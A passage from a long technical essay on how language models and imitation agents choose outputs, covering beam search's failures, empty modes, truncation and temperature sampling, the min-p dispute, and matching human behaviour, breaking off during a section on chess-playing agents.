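Developers now warn users about this. Alibaba's documentation for its Qwen3 models recommends a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning and warns that greedy choice can cause "endless repetitions". Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends 1.0 and says that lower values may lead to looping. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1. Some newer models ignore any temperature the user sets. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page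 says this of that model, and OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, reports the same of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

Beam search is still used where the input largely determines the length of the output. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, gives translation and summarisation as examples and describes beam search as less suitable for dialogue and stories.

Researchers have also tried beam search on whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, let each of $k$ partial solutions produce $k$ possible next steps and kept the $k$ highest-scoring of the $k^2$ results. They tested three models of seven or eight billion parameters on 5,975 questions. When the score was the model's own average confidence per token, a beam of four didn't improve accuracy for one model and lowered it for the other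 two by 5.4 and 3.9 percentage points. Averaging per token doesn't automatically favour short answers, so the loss must have another cause. When the score came from a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps, the same search raised accuracy by between 3.4 and 8.9 points.

Their explanation is that a search also selects for errors in the score. Suppose one of $n$ candidates is right, and each score contains random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest-scoring wrong candidate then gets an undeserved bonus of about

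$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}.$$

With 16 candidates, the bonus from picking the highest score is about $2.3\sigma$. If the right step is better by less than that, the search will often choose a wrong one, and adding candidates makes this more likely. A sampled step gets no such bonus because it isn't chosen for its score.

### Four explanations

Researchers disagree about why the most probable output is so poor. The main explanations differ on whether a model that exactly matched the source of its training data would have the same fault.

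| Proposed cause | Would a perfect model have the fault? | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| People's own most probable output is atypical | Yes | A task with fewer acceptable outputs |
| The model misjudges lengths and repetitions | No | A more accurate model |
| The training objective distorts the probabilities | No | A different objective |
| The training data contain faulty outputs | Yes | Cleaner data, or conditioning that rules the faulty outputs out |

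The first explanation applies the argument about typical sets to language. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that it should hold there because people avoid stating the obvious, so they seldom choose the most predictable word many times in a row. If this is right, a model's samples should resemble human text even when its most probable output does not.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, tested this on translation between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali. Samples from their systems were close to human translations in length, and mostly also in word choice and order. Beam search outputs were usually too short and matched the training data less well. The systems also spread probability over a very large number of translations. The distinct translations among 1,000 samples covered, on average, only 16% to 58% of the total probability, depending on the language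 pair. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most probable translation is close to arbitrary, and that researchers had blamed the models for a fault of the search.

But an atypical output isn't necessarily absurd. An office worker might occasionally go an hour without a pause, but translators don't hand in blank pages. The spread of probability over many possible translations can explain why the best real translation has a tiny probability, but the empty translation's larger probability must have some other cause.

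### One blank in a thousand

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that faulty training data are enough to make the mode a bad output. MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, is the field's name for choosing the mode. Suppose that one training output in 1,000 is empty by mistake and the rest are spread evenly over a million good wordings. A perfect model gives the empty output a probability of one in 1,000 and each good wording about one in a million, so the empty output is the mode. An agent that samples from this model would still write something good 99.9% of the time.

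In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is spread evenly over $m$ bad outputs and the rest over $N$ good ones, a bad output is the mode whenever

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{m} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \varepsilon > \frac{m}{N+m}.$$

Yoshida and colleagues calculate how much of the data ten bad outputs must make up before a bad output becomes the most probable one. For a simple sentence with 20 good translations, the share is a third. For the abstract of a scientific paper, which they suppose has $2^{100}$ good versions, it is $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$, which is lower than any amount of cleaning could achieve in a real dataset.

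Good outputs are not all equally probable, so a bad output becomes the mode only if it is more probable than the most probable good one. In the office example, that good output has a probability of one in 560, so faulty equipment would have to blank about one hour in 560 before a blank record became the mode. Cleaning the data might work for behaviour this repetitive.

If this argument is right, empty modes should become more common as the number of good outputs grows, even if the empty output becomes less probable. Yoshida and colleagues found this pattern in a Chinese–English translation system whose mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences. Longer sentences had empty modes more often, even though their empty translations were less probable, because the probability of good translations fell faster. In Meta's LLaMA-7B model, the mode was empty for 70.7% of prompts, and most of the exceptions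 were factual questions with one answer. In two versions trained further on instructions and replies, the mode was empty for 16% and 7.7% of prompts.

They then searched for the most probable output of a given length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation system's most probable output overall was empty, with a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The most probable translation of exactly 12 tokens was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", with a probability of about 1 in 15,000. Nearly all the most probable outputs of a given length were fluent and relevant, provided the length left room for a full sentence. The test stopped at 12 tokens because exact search was too computationally demanding beyond that.

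A test on LLaMA-7B, whose modes had other faults such as repeating the prompt, used a beam search that favoured outputs a classifier expected to be good. Human raters preferred its results to those of ordinary beam search 55% of the time, and preferred the ordinary results 30.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the classifier was trained on general quality ratings and could have improved the text in ways unrelated to contamination.

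The length test shows that a probable output can be good, but not that contamination produced the empty modes, since fixing the length would also hide a model's own bias towards short outputs. Other evidence suggests that contamination isn't the only cause. Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, cites an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which a translation model still gave empty outputs a higher probability than human translations after every empty example had been removed from its training data.

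Eikema hypothesises a further cause but has not tested it. Most contexts appear only once in the training data, so a model has to treat different contexts as similar to learn from them. Some of these groupings will be wrong, and the model then gives some probability to words that suit one context but not the other. Over a whole sequence, these small errors spread the probability still further.

### Grammar correction and the training objective

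Some researchers attribute the fault to training models to predict one token at a time. At each step, the model has to reserve the right amount of probability for everything that could follow, and Stahlberg and Byrne cite researchers who argue that this is hard to learn and favours short outputs. If this training objective were enough to cause the fault, the fault should appear in every task that uses it.

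Grammar correction does not have this problem. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) trained translation and grammar-correction models with the same architecture and kind of objective. They measured each task's uncertainty by how many edits it takes to turn one person's answer into another's, relative to the length of the answers. Different people's translations of the same sentence varied much more than their corrections of the same sentence.

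Translation quality peaked at a beam of four and then fell sharply, while grammar correction quality levelled off at about ten. In grammar correction, beams larger than ten always found the most probable output. In translation, even a beam of 500 missed it for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair. The grammar model gave its most probable correction a probability of 40% on average. Within each task, the search made more errors on the more uncertain sentences.

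So the objective can't be the whole cause, though it may add to the problem when many outputs are acceptable. The result fits both the first explanation and Yoshida and colleagues' argument, because when a distribution is concentrated, its mode is typical and rare faults are less likely to produce the most probable output.

### Why a student loops when its teacher doesn't

There is direct evidence that reasoning models loop because they have learned the wrong probabilities. Developers often train a small model to imitate the output of a larger one. Because the demonstrator is also a model, researchers can check what it would have done in the same situation. Pipis and colleagues found that, under greedy choice, one such student looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher in 4%. When they gave the teacher one of the student's responses, cut off just before the final loop, the teacher continued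 greedily without looping.

They explain how this can happen even when the student learns as well as it can. Suppose that at some point in a problem the teacher makes progress 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. Restating is easy to learn, but the useful next step differs from problem to problem, and the student can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one here. The student fits the teacher's records best by giving each of the five steps a probability of 14% and restating 30%. Under greedy choice, the teacher always makes progress and the student always restates. In general, if the easy action has probability $p$ and the student can't tell which of $n$ hard actions is the useful one, it gives each hard action a probability of $(1-p)/n$, which falls below $p$ once $n$ is large enough.

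Small models that Pipis and colleagues trained on an artificial path-finding task behaved this way. Raising the temperature reduced the looping, but the models took much longer than a perfect learner would, because they still assigned too little probability to the useful step.

If the student in this example samples its actions, it restates facts exactly as often as its teacher, 30% of the time. If it always picks the most probable action, it restates them every time. This can happen when the probability of doing something useful is split across several acceptable actions, by the learner's uncertainty, or by both, so that a single easy alternative is more probable than any one useful action.

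### Choosing the output most like the others

Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces the most probable output with the one that is most similar, on average, to everything the model might have produced. In the version that Eikema and Aziz (2021) study in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, the system draws $N$ plain samples $y_1, \dots, y_N$, compares each with all of them, and returns

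$$\hat y = \arg\max_{h \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} u(y_n, h),$$

where $u$ measures how similar two outputs are. An empty translation loses even if it turns up among the samples, because it has no words in common with the rest. If $u$ counts only exact matches, the best possible answer is the mode again, so the benefit comes from giving credit for partial similarity.

More computation improves the output of minimum Bayes risk decoding rather than worsening it. Eikema and Aziz raised the number of samples from 30 to 405, and translation quality kept improving, although 405 samples need 164,025 comparisons per sentence. In *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025), Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the shortfall from the best possible answer shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as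 many samples should roughly halve it.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding works less well when the good outputs fall into distinct groups. In *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025) asked a customer-service model to help with a faulty router by giving either repair steps or a draft email to the shop, but not both. The standard method chose a reply that mixed the two, because it was somewhat similar to every other candidate. In tests with replies of different types, such as questions and statements, the standard method's choice was the best of its type in only 36% or 48% of cases, depending on the similarity measure. Some versions of the method can construct an answer that the model never produced, as *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) does by design.

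Even when the answer is good, the method returns only one. If the office agent judges similarity by the number of pauses, it will always return an hour with about six pauses, never one with three or nine. If it instead counts the minutes in which two hours agree, it will choose the sampled hour with the fewest pauses, because continuing is the best match for any single minute, and so it will repeat much of the fault of greedy choice.

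The number of samples controls the trade-off. With $N = 1$ there is nothing to compare, so the method is the same as plain sampling. As $N$ grows, the answer gets closer to the best single representative and varies less from run to run. A large $N$ suits someone who wants one translation, but a developer who needs a thousand simulated customers would get nearly identical ones.

### When the most probable action is to do nothing

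For agents that act in real time, the equivalent of the empty translation is doing nothing new, because that is what people do at most moments. Zhang and colleagues give an example from conversation, where "I don't know" is a reasonable remark, but a chatbot that said it at every turn would be a poor companion.

A speech model can stay silent for the same reason that the student model restates facts. Suppose it chooses a sound or silence ten times a second, and someone has just asked it a question. At each step, people in its place would start to speak with probability 0.6. That probability is spread over many opening sounds, none above 0.05, so silence is the most probable choice at 0.4. A greedy agent would therefore stay silent at every step, although people would usually answer at once.

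In driving, the most probable action can be unrepresentative because of timing rather than variety in behaviour. Suppose drivers at a clear junction wait three seconds on average before pulling away, and the policy makes ten decisions a second. If the policy ignores how long the car has already waited, it gives pulling away a probability of 1 in 30 at each step. A sampling agent then waits three seconds on average, as people do, but a greedy agent never moves because waiting is more probable at every step.

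The result depends on how often the agent decides. With one decision every five seconds, the same drivers would pull away with a probability of 82%, so the greedy agent would go at its first opportunity. A policy with a memory of how long it has waited also helps, but not enough to make a greedy agent typical. If all drivers pull away between two and four seconds after stopping, with every moment in between equally common, pulling away becomes more probable than waiting only in the last tenth of a second, so the greedy agent would be as slow as the slowest driver.

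A search over whole trajectories wouldn't solve this. If the chance of pulling away is 1 in 30 at each step, the chance of staying parked for a full minute is about 1 in 700 million. But if the most probable driving action has a probability of 0.9 at each step, any particular minute of driving is less probable by a factor of at least $10^{20}$. The search would still return the parked car, because staying parked is a single trajectory, while the probability of driving is spread over a huge number of them.

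An agent in a video game faces both problems. Players leave the controls alone in many frames, and when they act, they spread their actions across many combinations of keys and mouse movements. Deleting the idle frames from the records would make a greedy agent move, but it would also teach the policy that people rarely wait, so an agent that sampled from it would act more often than players do.

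## Sampling action by action

An agent that samples each action from its policy avoids the faults of a search. If the policy's probabilities equal the demonstrators', its behaviour is exactly representative, and changing the probabilities in any situation the agent reaches makes it less so. When the aim is representative behaviour, the only reason to change the probabilities is that they differ from the demonstrators'.

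In practice, most language models sample from altered probabilities. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that the software for running these models offers a temperature setting and several ways to remove improbable tokens.

### Temperature and truncation

Temperature raises every probability to the same power and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With temperature $\tau$, an action $a$ gets the probability

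$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged, and as $\tau$ grows all actions approach equal probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the same rule as dividing the model's raw scores by $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities. It lists common settings of 0 (greedy choice) for code, 0.7 for factual tasks and 1.0 to 1.2 for creative writing. These settings are chosen for quality and variety, not to match how people behave.

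Temperature never removes an action completely, but truncation does. It keeps a set $C$ of actions at each step and rescales their probabilities:

$$p_C(a) = \frac{p(a)}{\sum_{b \in C} p(b)} \quad \text{for } a \text{ in } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The truncation rules differ only in how they choose $C$.

| Rule | Actions it keeps |
|---|---|
| Top-k | the $k$ most probable |
| Nucleus, or top-p | the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $s$ |
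| Min-p | those with $p(a) \ge r \cdot \max_b p(b)$ |
| Probability floor, or epsilon sampling | those with $p(a) \ge \epsilon$ |

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling to remedy the repetition they had found. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* and recommend an $r$ of 0.05 to 0.1. The min-p threshold rises with the probability of the most probable token, so it removes more tokens when the model is confident. Eta sampling, a variant of the probability floor, lowers the floor when the entropy is high.

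The order of the steps matters when a designer combines temperature with nucleus sampling or min-p. The office workers' policy gives probability 0.9 to continuing and 0.1 to pausing. At temperature 0.5, the probability of continuing rises to 0.988, so nucleus sampling with $s = 0.95$ then removes the pause. If nucleus sampling is applied first, it keeps both actions, and the agent still pauses occasionally. The order doesn't matter for top-k, because temperature doesn't change which actions are most probable.

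### Locally typical sampling

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues based their rule on a theory of how people communicate. A very predictable word conveys almost no information, and a very surprising one may confuse the listener, so an efficient speaker should avoid both. They cite research suggesting that languages with more information in each unit of speech are spoken more slowly. They hypothesise that each word of natural text has a surprisal close to the entropy at that point.

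They require this at every word because a passage with a garbled first half and a very predictable second half could have the right average surprisal and still read badly. They think language models don't fully capture this property of human text, and that a decoding rule that enforces it might compensate.

Locally typical sampling does the following at each step:

1. Compute the entropy of the next action, $H_t = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$.
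2. For each action, compute how far its surprisal is from that entropy, $\left|-\log_2 p(a) - H_t\right|$.
3. Sort the actions by this distance, with the closest first.
4. Keep actions from the top of the list until their probabilities add up to at least $s$.
5. Rescale the probabilities of the kept actions and draw one.

Locally typical sampling works like nucleus sampling, except that it sorts actions by how close their surprisal is to the average instead of from most to least probable.

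The theory behind the rule concerns the locally typical set, which contains every sequence whose surprisal at each step is within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of that step's entropy. If the steps are independent and have the same distribution, this set lies inside the ordinary typical set with the same tolerance, because when every step's surprisal is within $\varepsilon$ of the entropy, the average surprisal must be too.

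For the office worker, this guarantee is true but useless. The information content of continuing differs from the entropy by 0.317 bits, and that of pausing by 2.853 bits. The tolerance of 0.16 bits, which gave a sensible typical set of three to nine pauses, excludes both actions, so the locally typical set is empty. With a tolerance between 0.317 and 2.853 bits, the set contains only the hour with no pauses. With a larger tolerance, it contains every possible hour.

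When steps depend on each other, locally typical steps no longer guarantee a typical sequence. Suppose someone wanders between a small room with two exits and a hall with eight, choosing each exit with equal probability. In each place, half the exits lead to the other place and half lead back to the same one. Every choice has exactly the expected surprisal, 1 bit in the room and 3 bits in the hall, so every possible walk is locally typical at every step. A typical long walk spends about half its time in each place and averages about 2 bits per step. A long walk that keeps returning to the small room averages only 1 bit per step, so it is far outside the typical set.

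### Two policies, eight rules

The table applies the rules to two earlier policies, the office worker over an hour and the speech model. The speech model assigns probability 0.4 to silence and, in this version, 0.01 to each of sixty opening sounds.

| Rule | Expected pauses per hour | Probability of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (the same as people) | 6 | 0.40 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.96 |
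| Top-k, $k = 10$ | 6 | 0.82 |
| Nucleus, $s = 0.9$ | 0 | 0.44 |
| Min-p, $r = 0.05$ | 6 | 1 |
| Probability floor, $\epsilon = 0.0009$ | 6 | 0.40 |
| Locally typical, $s = 0.9$ | 0 | 0.40 |
| Locally typical, $s = 0.5$ | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 0.5, the probability of a pause falls from 0.1 to $0.01/(0.81+0.01)$, or about 0.012. Nearly half of the agent's hours then have no pause, compared with one in 560 of the workers' hours.

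Nucleus and locally typical sampling at 0.9 remove pauses, because continuing has a probability of 0.9 and its surprisal is closer to the entropy. Locally typical sampling therefore produces only an hour without pauses, which isn't typical. At 0.91, both rules keep the pause and leave the probabilities unchanged. Lowering the setting from 0.91 to 0.9 would therefore take an agent from six pauses an hour to none.

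In the speech policy, the entropy is

$$H = 0.4 \times 1.32 + 0.6 \times 6.64 \approx 4.5 \text{ bits.}$$

Silence, the most common action, has a surprisal of 1.32 bits, which is 3.2 bits below the entropy. Each sound is only 2.1 bits above the entropy, so locally typical sampling ranks all sixty sounds ahead of silence. At a setting of 0.5, it keeps fifty of the sounds and the agent is never silent. Min-p removes every sound, because each has a probability of 0.01 and the threshold is $0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.02$, so the agent never speaks.

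The harm depends on the setting as well as the rule. Min-p with $r = 0.02$ and locally typical sampling at 0.95 would each leave both policies unchanged. But a designer can't tell which settings are harmless without knowing how often people take the actions that the rule would remove.

### Does human text stay near the entropy?

Meister and colleagues tested their hypothesis on human text from three language-generation tasks. For each word, they subtracted the model's entropy at that point from the word's surprisal. The distribution of these differences had a peak, with an average close to zero in all three tasks.

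The average is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because surprisal equals entropy on average, by definition, in anything drawn from a policy's own distribution. For the worker, the difference is −0.317 bits in 90% of minutes and +2.853 bits in the other 10%, which averages exactly zero although no single minute is close to zero. An average near zero shows that the model's uncertainty is about right. Only the narrowness of the peak could show that people avoid words with unusual surprisal, and the truncation tests below show that people use such words regularly.

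In a companion study of whole texts, *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) generated stories and news summaries with rules ranging from greedy choice and beam search to plain and nucleus sampling. They collected human ratings of more than 3,000 texts and estimated the model's entropy for each prompt from 100 plain samples. In story generation, the surprisal of human-written texts and of the best-rated machine texts clustered around this entropy. The worst-rated texts had much lower surprisal.

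They also pooled the human text for each prompt with the three highest-ranked texts and measured what share fell within one standard deviation of the entropy. This share was significantly higher than among plain samples from the same model, and texts inside this range were rated better on average than those outside it.

This supports the earlier finding that people dislike the output of a search, but it doesn't show that an agent should keep to the middle of the range. If good texts fall in the middle more often than the model's plain samples do, an agent that produces only good texts has a narrower spread than the model. The pooled test can't show whether the agent's spread is also narrower than people's, because it mixes human texts with machine texts selected for quality.

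### Better ratings, worse resemblance

Meister and colleagues' test of locally typical sampling shows the difference between quality and resemblance. They further trained a large version of GPT-2 on stories people wrote in response to prompts. For each rule, five raters scored 200 stories from 1 to 5 on fluency, coherence and interest. The researchers also computed MAUVE, which compares the whole collection with human stories and is 1 when they match.

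| Stories from | Average rating | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.12 | – |
| Plain sampling | 4.13 | 0.95 |
| Top-k, $k = 30$ | 4.13 | 0.88 |
| Nucleus, $s = 0.95$ | 4.13 | 0.95 |
| Locally typical, $s = 0.2$ | 4.15 | 0.78 |
| Locally typical, $s = 0.95$ | 4.13 | 0.96 |

The setting with the highest rating had the lowest MAUVE of all the rules tested. Its lead in the ratings is tiny given the standard error of 0.02 on each average, but its deficit in MAUVE is large. Results were similar for news summaries, where the 0.2 setting again had the lowest MAUVE, at 0.72, and beam search had the highest rating, at 4.35 against 4.31 for human-written summaries.

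Raters judge one text at a time, so they can't notice what is missing from a collection. People write some dull stories and some strange ones, and an agent that left both out could get better ratings than people do while resembling them less. Scoring higher than people is therefore no evidence that an agent is representative, and if raters can reliably tell its texts from human ones, the higher score is evidence that it isn't.

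In the story test, plain sampling did about as well as any other method on both measures, probably because the model had been trained on thousands of stories of exactly this kind and so had less error for another rule to correct. Locally typical sampling at 0.95 scored 0.01 higher on MAUVE, too small a difference to support the theory behind it.

### The case from model error

The best argument for changing the probabilities is that plain samples from language models get worse as they get longer. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measure this by comparing the model's average entropy per token on text it samples with its average log loss on human text. For a perfect model, the two would be equal.

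The tests covered four families of models, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems. Log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly through each passage. The entropy of the sampled text kept rising for up to 1,024 tokens, as errors became part of the text the model was continuing.

Larger models were hardly better at articles and stories. Cao and colleagues fitted the gap to a power of model size, and for text the exponents were close to zero. At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the gap tenfold would take $10^{10}$ times as much data. For code the exponent was about −0.3, so roughly two thousand times as much data would be enough.

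They explain the difference with a simple model in which a sampled token throws the text off course if it appeared only once in training. With $m$ training tokens, the chance of drawing such a token is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how quickly frequency falls from common tokens to rare ones. In ordinary text $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the chance barely falls as the data grow, because more data also bring in new rare words. In the code dataset $\alpha$ was about 1.5, and the chance falls with the cube root of $m$.

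Lowering the temperature to between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced the entropy but raised the log loss on human text. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, had the same two effects. Some of the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy, so a temperature below 1 moves agents built on them further from human behaviour.

The trade-off may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues prove that a different correction would fix the entropy without raising the log loss, if a program can accurately predict how much entropy will follow each possible token. The correction lowers the probability of tokens that tend to lead to confused text, but not of tokens that are merely rare. It takes too much computation to use as it stands, because it needs a separate predictor for every step and every candidate token.

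### The rare actions that truncation removes

Truncation removes rare human actions along with the model's errors. Suppose in some situation the policy puts a share $\delta$ of its probability on actions that no person would take, and the rest matches people. Plain sampling then has a total variation distance of $\delta$ from people. If a truncation rule removes all the bad actions but also removes actions that people take with a combined probability of $r$, the distance is $r$. For a single step, truncation brings the policy closer to people only if $r$ is smaller than $\delta$.

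Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured $r$ for text in *The Truncation Blind Spot*. They checked whether a given rule would have allowed the writer's choice at each token in 5,261 human-written passages. The figures are averages over five open models.

| Rule | Human tokens it makes impossible |
|---|---|
| Top-k, $k = 10$ | 18.8% |
| Top-k, $k = 50$ | 8.1% |
| Nucleus, $s = 0.9$ | 8.8% |
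| Nucleus, $s = 0.95$ | 4.7% |
| Locally typical, $s = 0.2$ | 54.9% |
| Locally typical, $s = 0.9$ | 8.8% |
| Probability floor, $\epsilon = 0.0003$ | 4.2% |

So on a single step, the gains from nucleus sampling at 0.9 match its losses only if the model puts nearly 9% of its probability on tokens that nobody would write. If exclusions were independent from token to token, only one in 10,000 human passages of 100 tokens would be possible under this rule. Exclusions tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher.

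The locally typical sampling setting with the best story ratings excludes more than half of what people write. At a setting of 0.9, the method excludes as much as nucleus sampling does, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it follows human habits more closely. People usually choose a word near the top of the model's ranking, with a median rank of 1 or 2, but they sometimes choose a very unexpected one, which raises the average rank to between 50 and 155. Locally typical sampling treats these unexpected words as atypical because their surprisal is high.

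The loss falls mainly on words that carry meaning. In a separate test with three GPT-2 models, keeping the ten most probable tokens excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". A probability floor does less damage because it doesn't limit how many tokens can stay, so it keeps many when many are reasonable. For every model, Garcés Arias and colleagues found a floor that excluded fewer human tokens than nucleus sampling at 0.9 while keeping fewer tokens on average.

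The share of human tokens that a rule excluded was close to the share of the model's probability it removed. People therefore use the improbable words about as often, in total, as the model predicts. This is evidence against the idea that the tail of the distribution is mostly noise, but it isn't conclusive, because the model could give the tail the right total probability and spread it over the wrong words. The test also used human text as the history. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the larger errors come later, when the model is continuing its own text and a single bad token can do more harm than the comparison of $r$ and $\delta$ shows.

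Missing words make machine text easy to recognise. Garcés Arias and colleagues trained classifiers on just two measurements, the average surprisal of a text and the variety of its phrases. Given one human and one machine text, the classifiers identified which was which about 97% of the time. A classifier trained only on the output of GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, did almost as well on much newer models. Switching from nucleus sampling to a probability floor made text from Qwen2-7B clearly harder to detect, but results for GPT2-XL were mixed. The researchers didn't check the quality of the text produced with the floor.

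The loss grows when one agent's output becomes the next agent's training data. If the office agent acts at temperature 0.5, and a second agent learns from its records and acts at the same temperature, the odds of a pause fall from 1:9 in the original data to 1:81 for the office agent and 1:6,561 for the second. The second agent pauses about once in 109 hours.

*Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with GPT-2. After the model was repeatedly trained on text it had generated with nucleus sampling at 0.8, the chance that two randomly chosen words of its output were the same rose from about 1 in 115 to 1 in 48. With plain sampling, it fell to about 1 in 190, so the text became more varied than at the start. Neither rule kept the distribution stable. The version that deteriorated least, of the four tested, used nucleus sampling at 0.95 and mixed 10% real text into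 each round of training.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p gave better and more varied text than other sampling rules, especially at high temperature. On school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B answered 18.4% correctly at temperature 1.5 with min-p and 0.7% with nucleus sampling. At temperature 0.7, nucleus sampling scored slightly higher than min-p, at 36.1% compared with 35.2%.

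Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the evidence for min-p. The original paper had left out a third of its human ratings, those for sampling with temperature alone. With these included, min-p was significantly better in one of twelve comparisons after correction for the number of tests. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested models from several families on the mathematics problems at 31 temperatures, trying the same number of settings for each rule. Min-p had no consistent advantage, though it scored higher for two of twelve models with one question format. In a second human study by min-p's inventors, min-p was ahead mainly in conditions where every rule did worse than at temperature 1.

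In a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) recalls that the work began after a doctoral student spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student concluded that all the sampling rules were roughly the same and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

La Rosa's experiment explains much of the disagreement. La Rosa tested thirteen open models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, holding everything else fixed. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered six models' general-knowledge scores by 17 to 38 percentage points and the other seven models' scores by at most 10. The six models' losses came from responses that rambled until they reached the length limit or never stated an answer, not from more wrong answers.

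For these fragile models, every truncation rule raised accuracy at temperature 1.3, and the best one brought it back to within six points of its level at 0.7. For the robust models, no rule clearly improved on temperature alone at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, which could be due to chance, although with only 50 questions per task the data can't exclude a gain of up to 9 points. The benefits that Nguyen and colleagues saw at high temperatures are therefore real, but they come from undoing damage that the temperature caused. A designer who wants representative behaviour has no reason to use such high temperatures unless the policy has too little entropy to begin with.

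### Newer rules based on entropy

Several recent rules use the whole distribution instead of one cut-off. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) criticises min-p for using only the top probability, since two distributions can have the same top probability but very different levels of uncertainty. In the speech example, silence at 0.4 could have one alternative at 0.4 or sixty at 0.01 each, and min-p would set the same threshold in both cases. Top-H instead limits the entropy of the actions it keeps.

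*p-less Sampling* (2025) and *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (2025) both present rules with no setting to tune. This would remove one source of the min-p dispute, in which the rule with more settings to try had an advantage. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) chooses its cut-off from the model's raw scores, in a way that temperature doesn't affect. In 200 comparisons with an earlier rule of this type, human judges preferred min-k 75 times and the earlier rule 67 times, and called 58 ties. Chance could easily produce that difference. La Rosa points out that in the paper's mathematics tests, top-k, nucleus sampling and min-p scored within a point of one another at temperature 1, and that the rules' scores diverged only above temperature 2.

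These tests mostly measure whether the output is correct or pleasing. An agent that stands in for people should make mistakes as often as they do, so higher accuracy isn't necessarily an improvement. None of these rules uses information about which improbable actions people really take. They use the shape of the policy's distribution as a proxy, and in the speech example the same shape can produce permanent silence under one rule and constant talking under another.

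### Fitting the rule to people

A designer with records of human behaviour can choose the setting that makes the agent's behaviour match them most closely. Suppose the office policy has learned to pause with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1. A temperature of about 1.34 restores the correct rate. The representative agent here has a temperature above 1, although most advice for text generation is to use one below 1.

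Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, had language models play the participants in nine published experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models usually reproduced the published effects, but their answers often had the wrong spread. Tuning the temperature and the truncation rule reduced the Wasserstein distance to the human answers, in some cases enough for a small open model to match or beat a larger commercial model at its default settings.

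A single temperature can correct only an error that has the same direction everywhere. If the office policy pauses too rarely in the morning and too often in the afternoon, a temperature above 1 improves the mornings and makes the afternoons worse. A tuned temperature could still produce the right number of pauses over the day, so the designer would have to check mornings and afternoons separately to find the error. The designer could then correct it by retraining the policy or using a different temperature for each period.

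## Matching the skill of human chess players

When researchers searched language models for the most probable text, the result was often obviously wrong, either empty or endlessly repetitive. A chess agent that always plays the most probable human move usually plays sensible games, but it can still be unrepresentative because it may play better than the people it learned from. Chess ratings can be used to measure this difference in skill.

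The Elo rating system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, a player rated $R$ should score, on average,

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R' - R)/400}}$$

against an opponent rated $R'$. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 to 91%. Lichess, the free chess site that supplied most of the data below, uses a descendant of this system. An agent that represents 1100-rated players should score about half against them.

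An engine can match a human player's rating without choosing the same moves, because a rating measures only results. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) weakened the leading chess engine, Stockfish, by limiting how many moves ahead it could look. These versions chose the same move as the human player only 33% to 41% of the time. Every version also predicted the moves of 1900-rated players better than those of 1100-rated players, so weakening the engine did not bring its moves closer to those of weak players.

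### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that don't

The same paper introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that imitate human players. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games by players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Maia plays the move its network rates most probable, without looking ahead.

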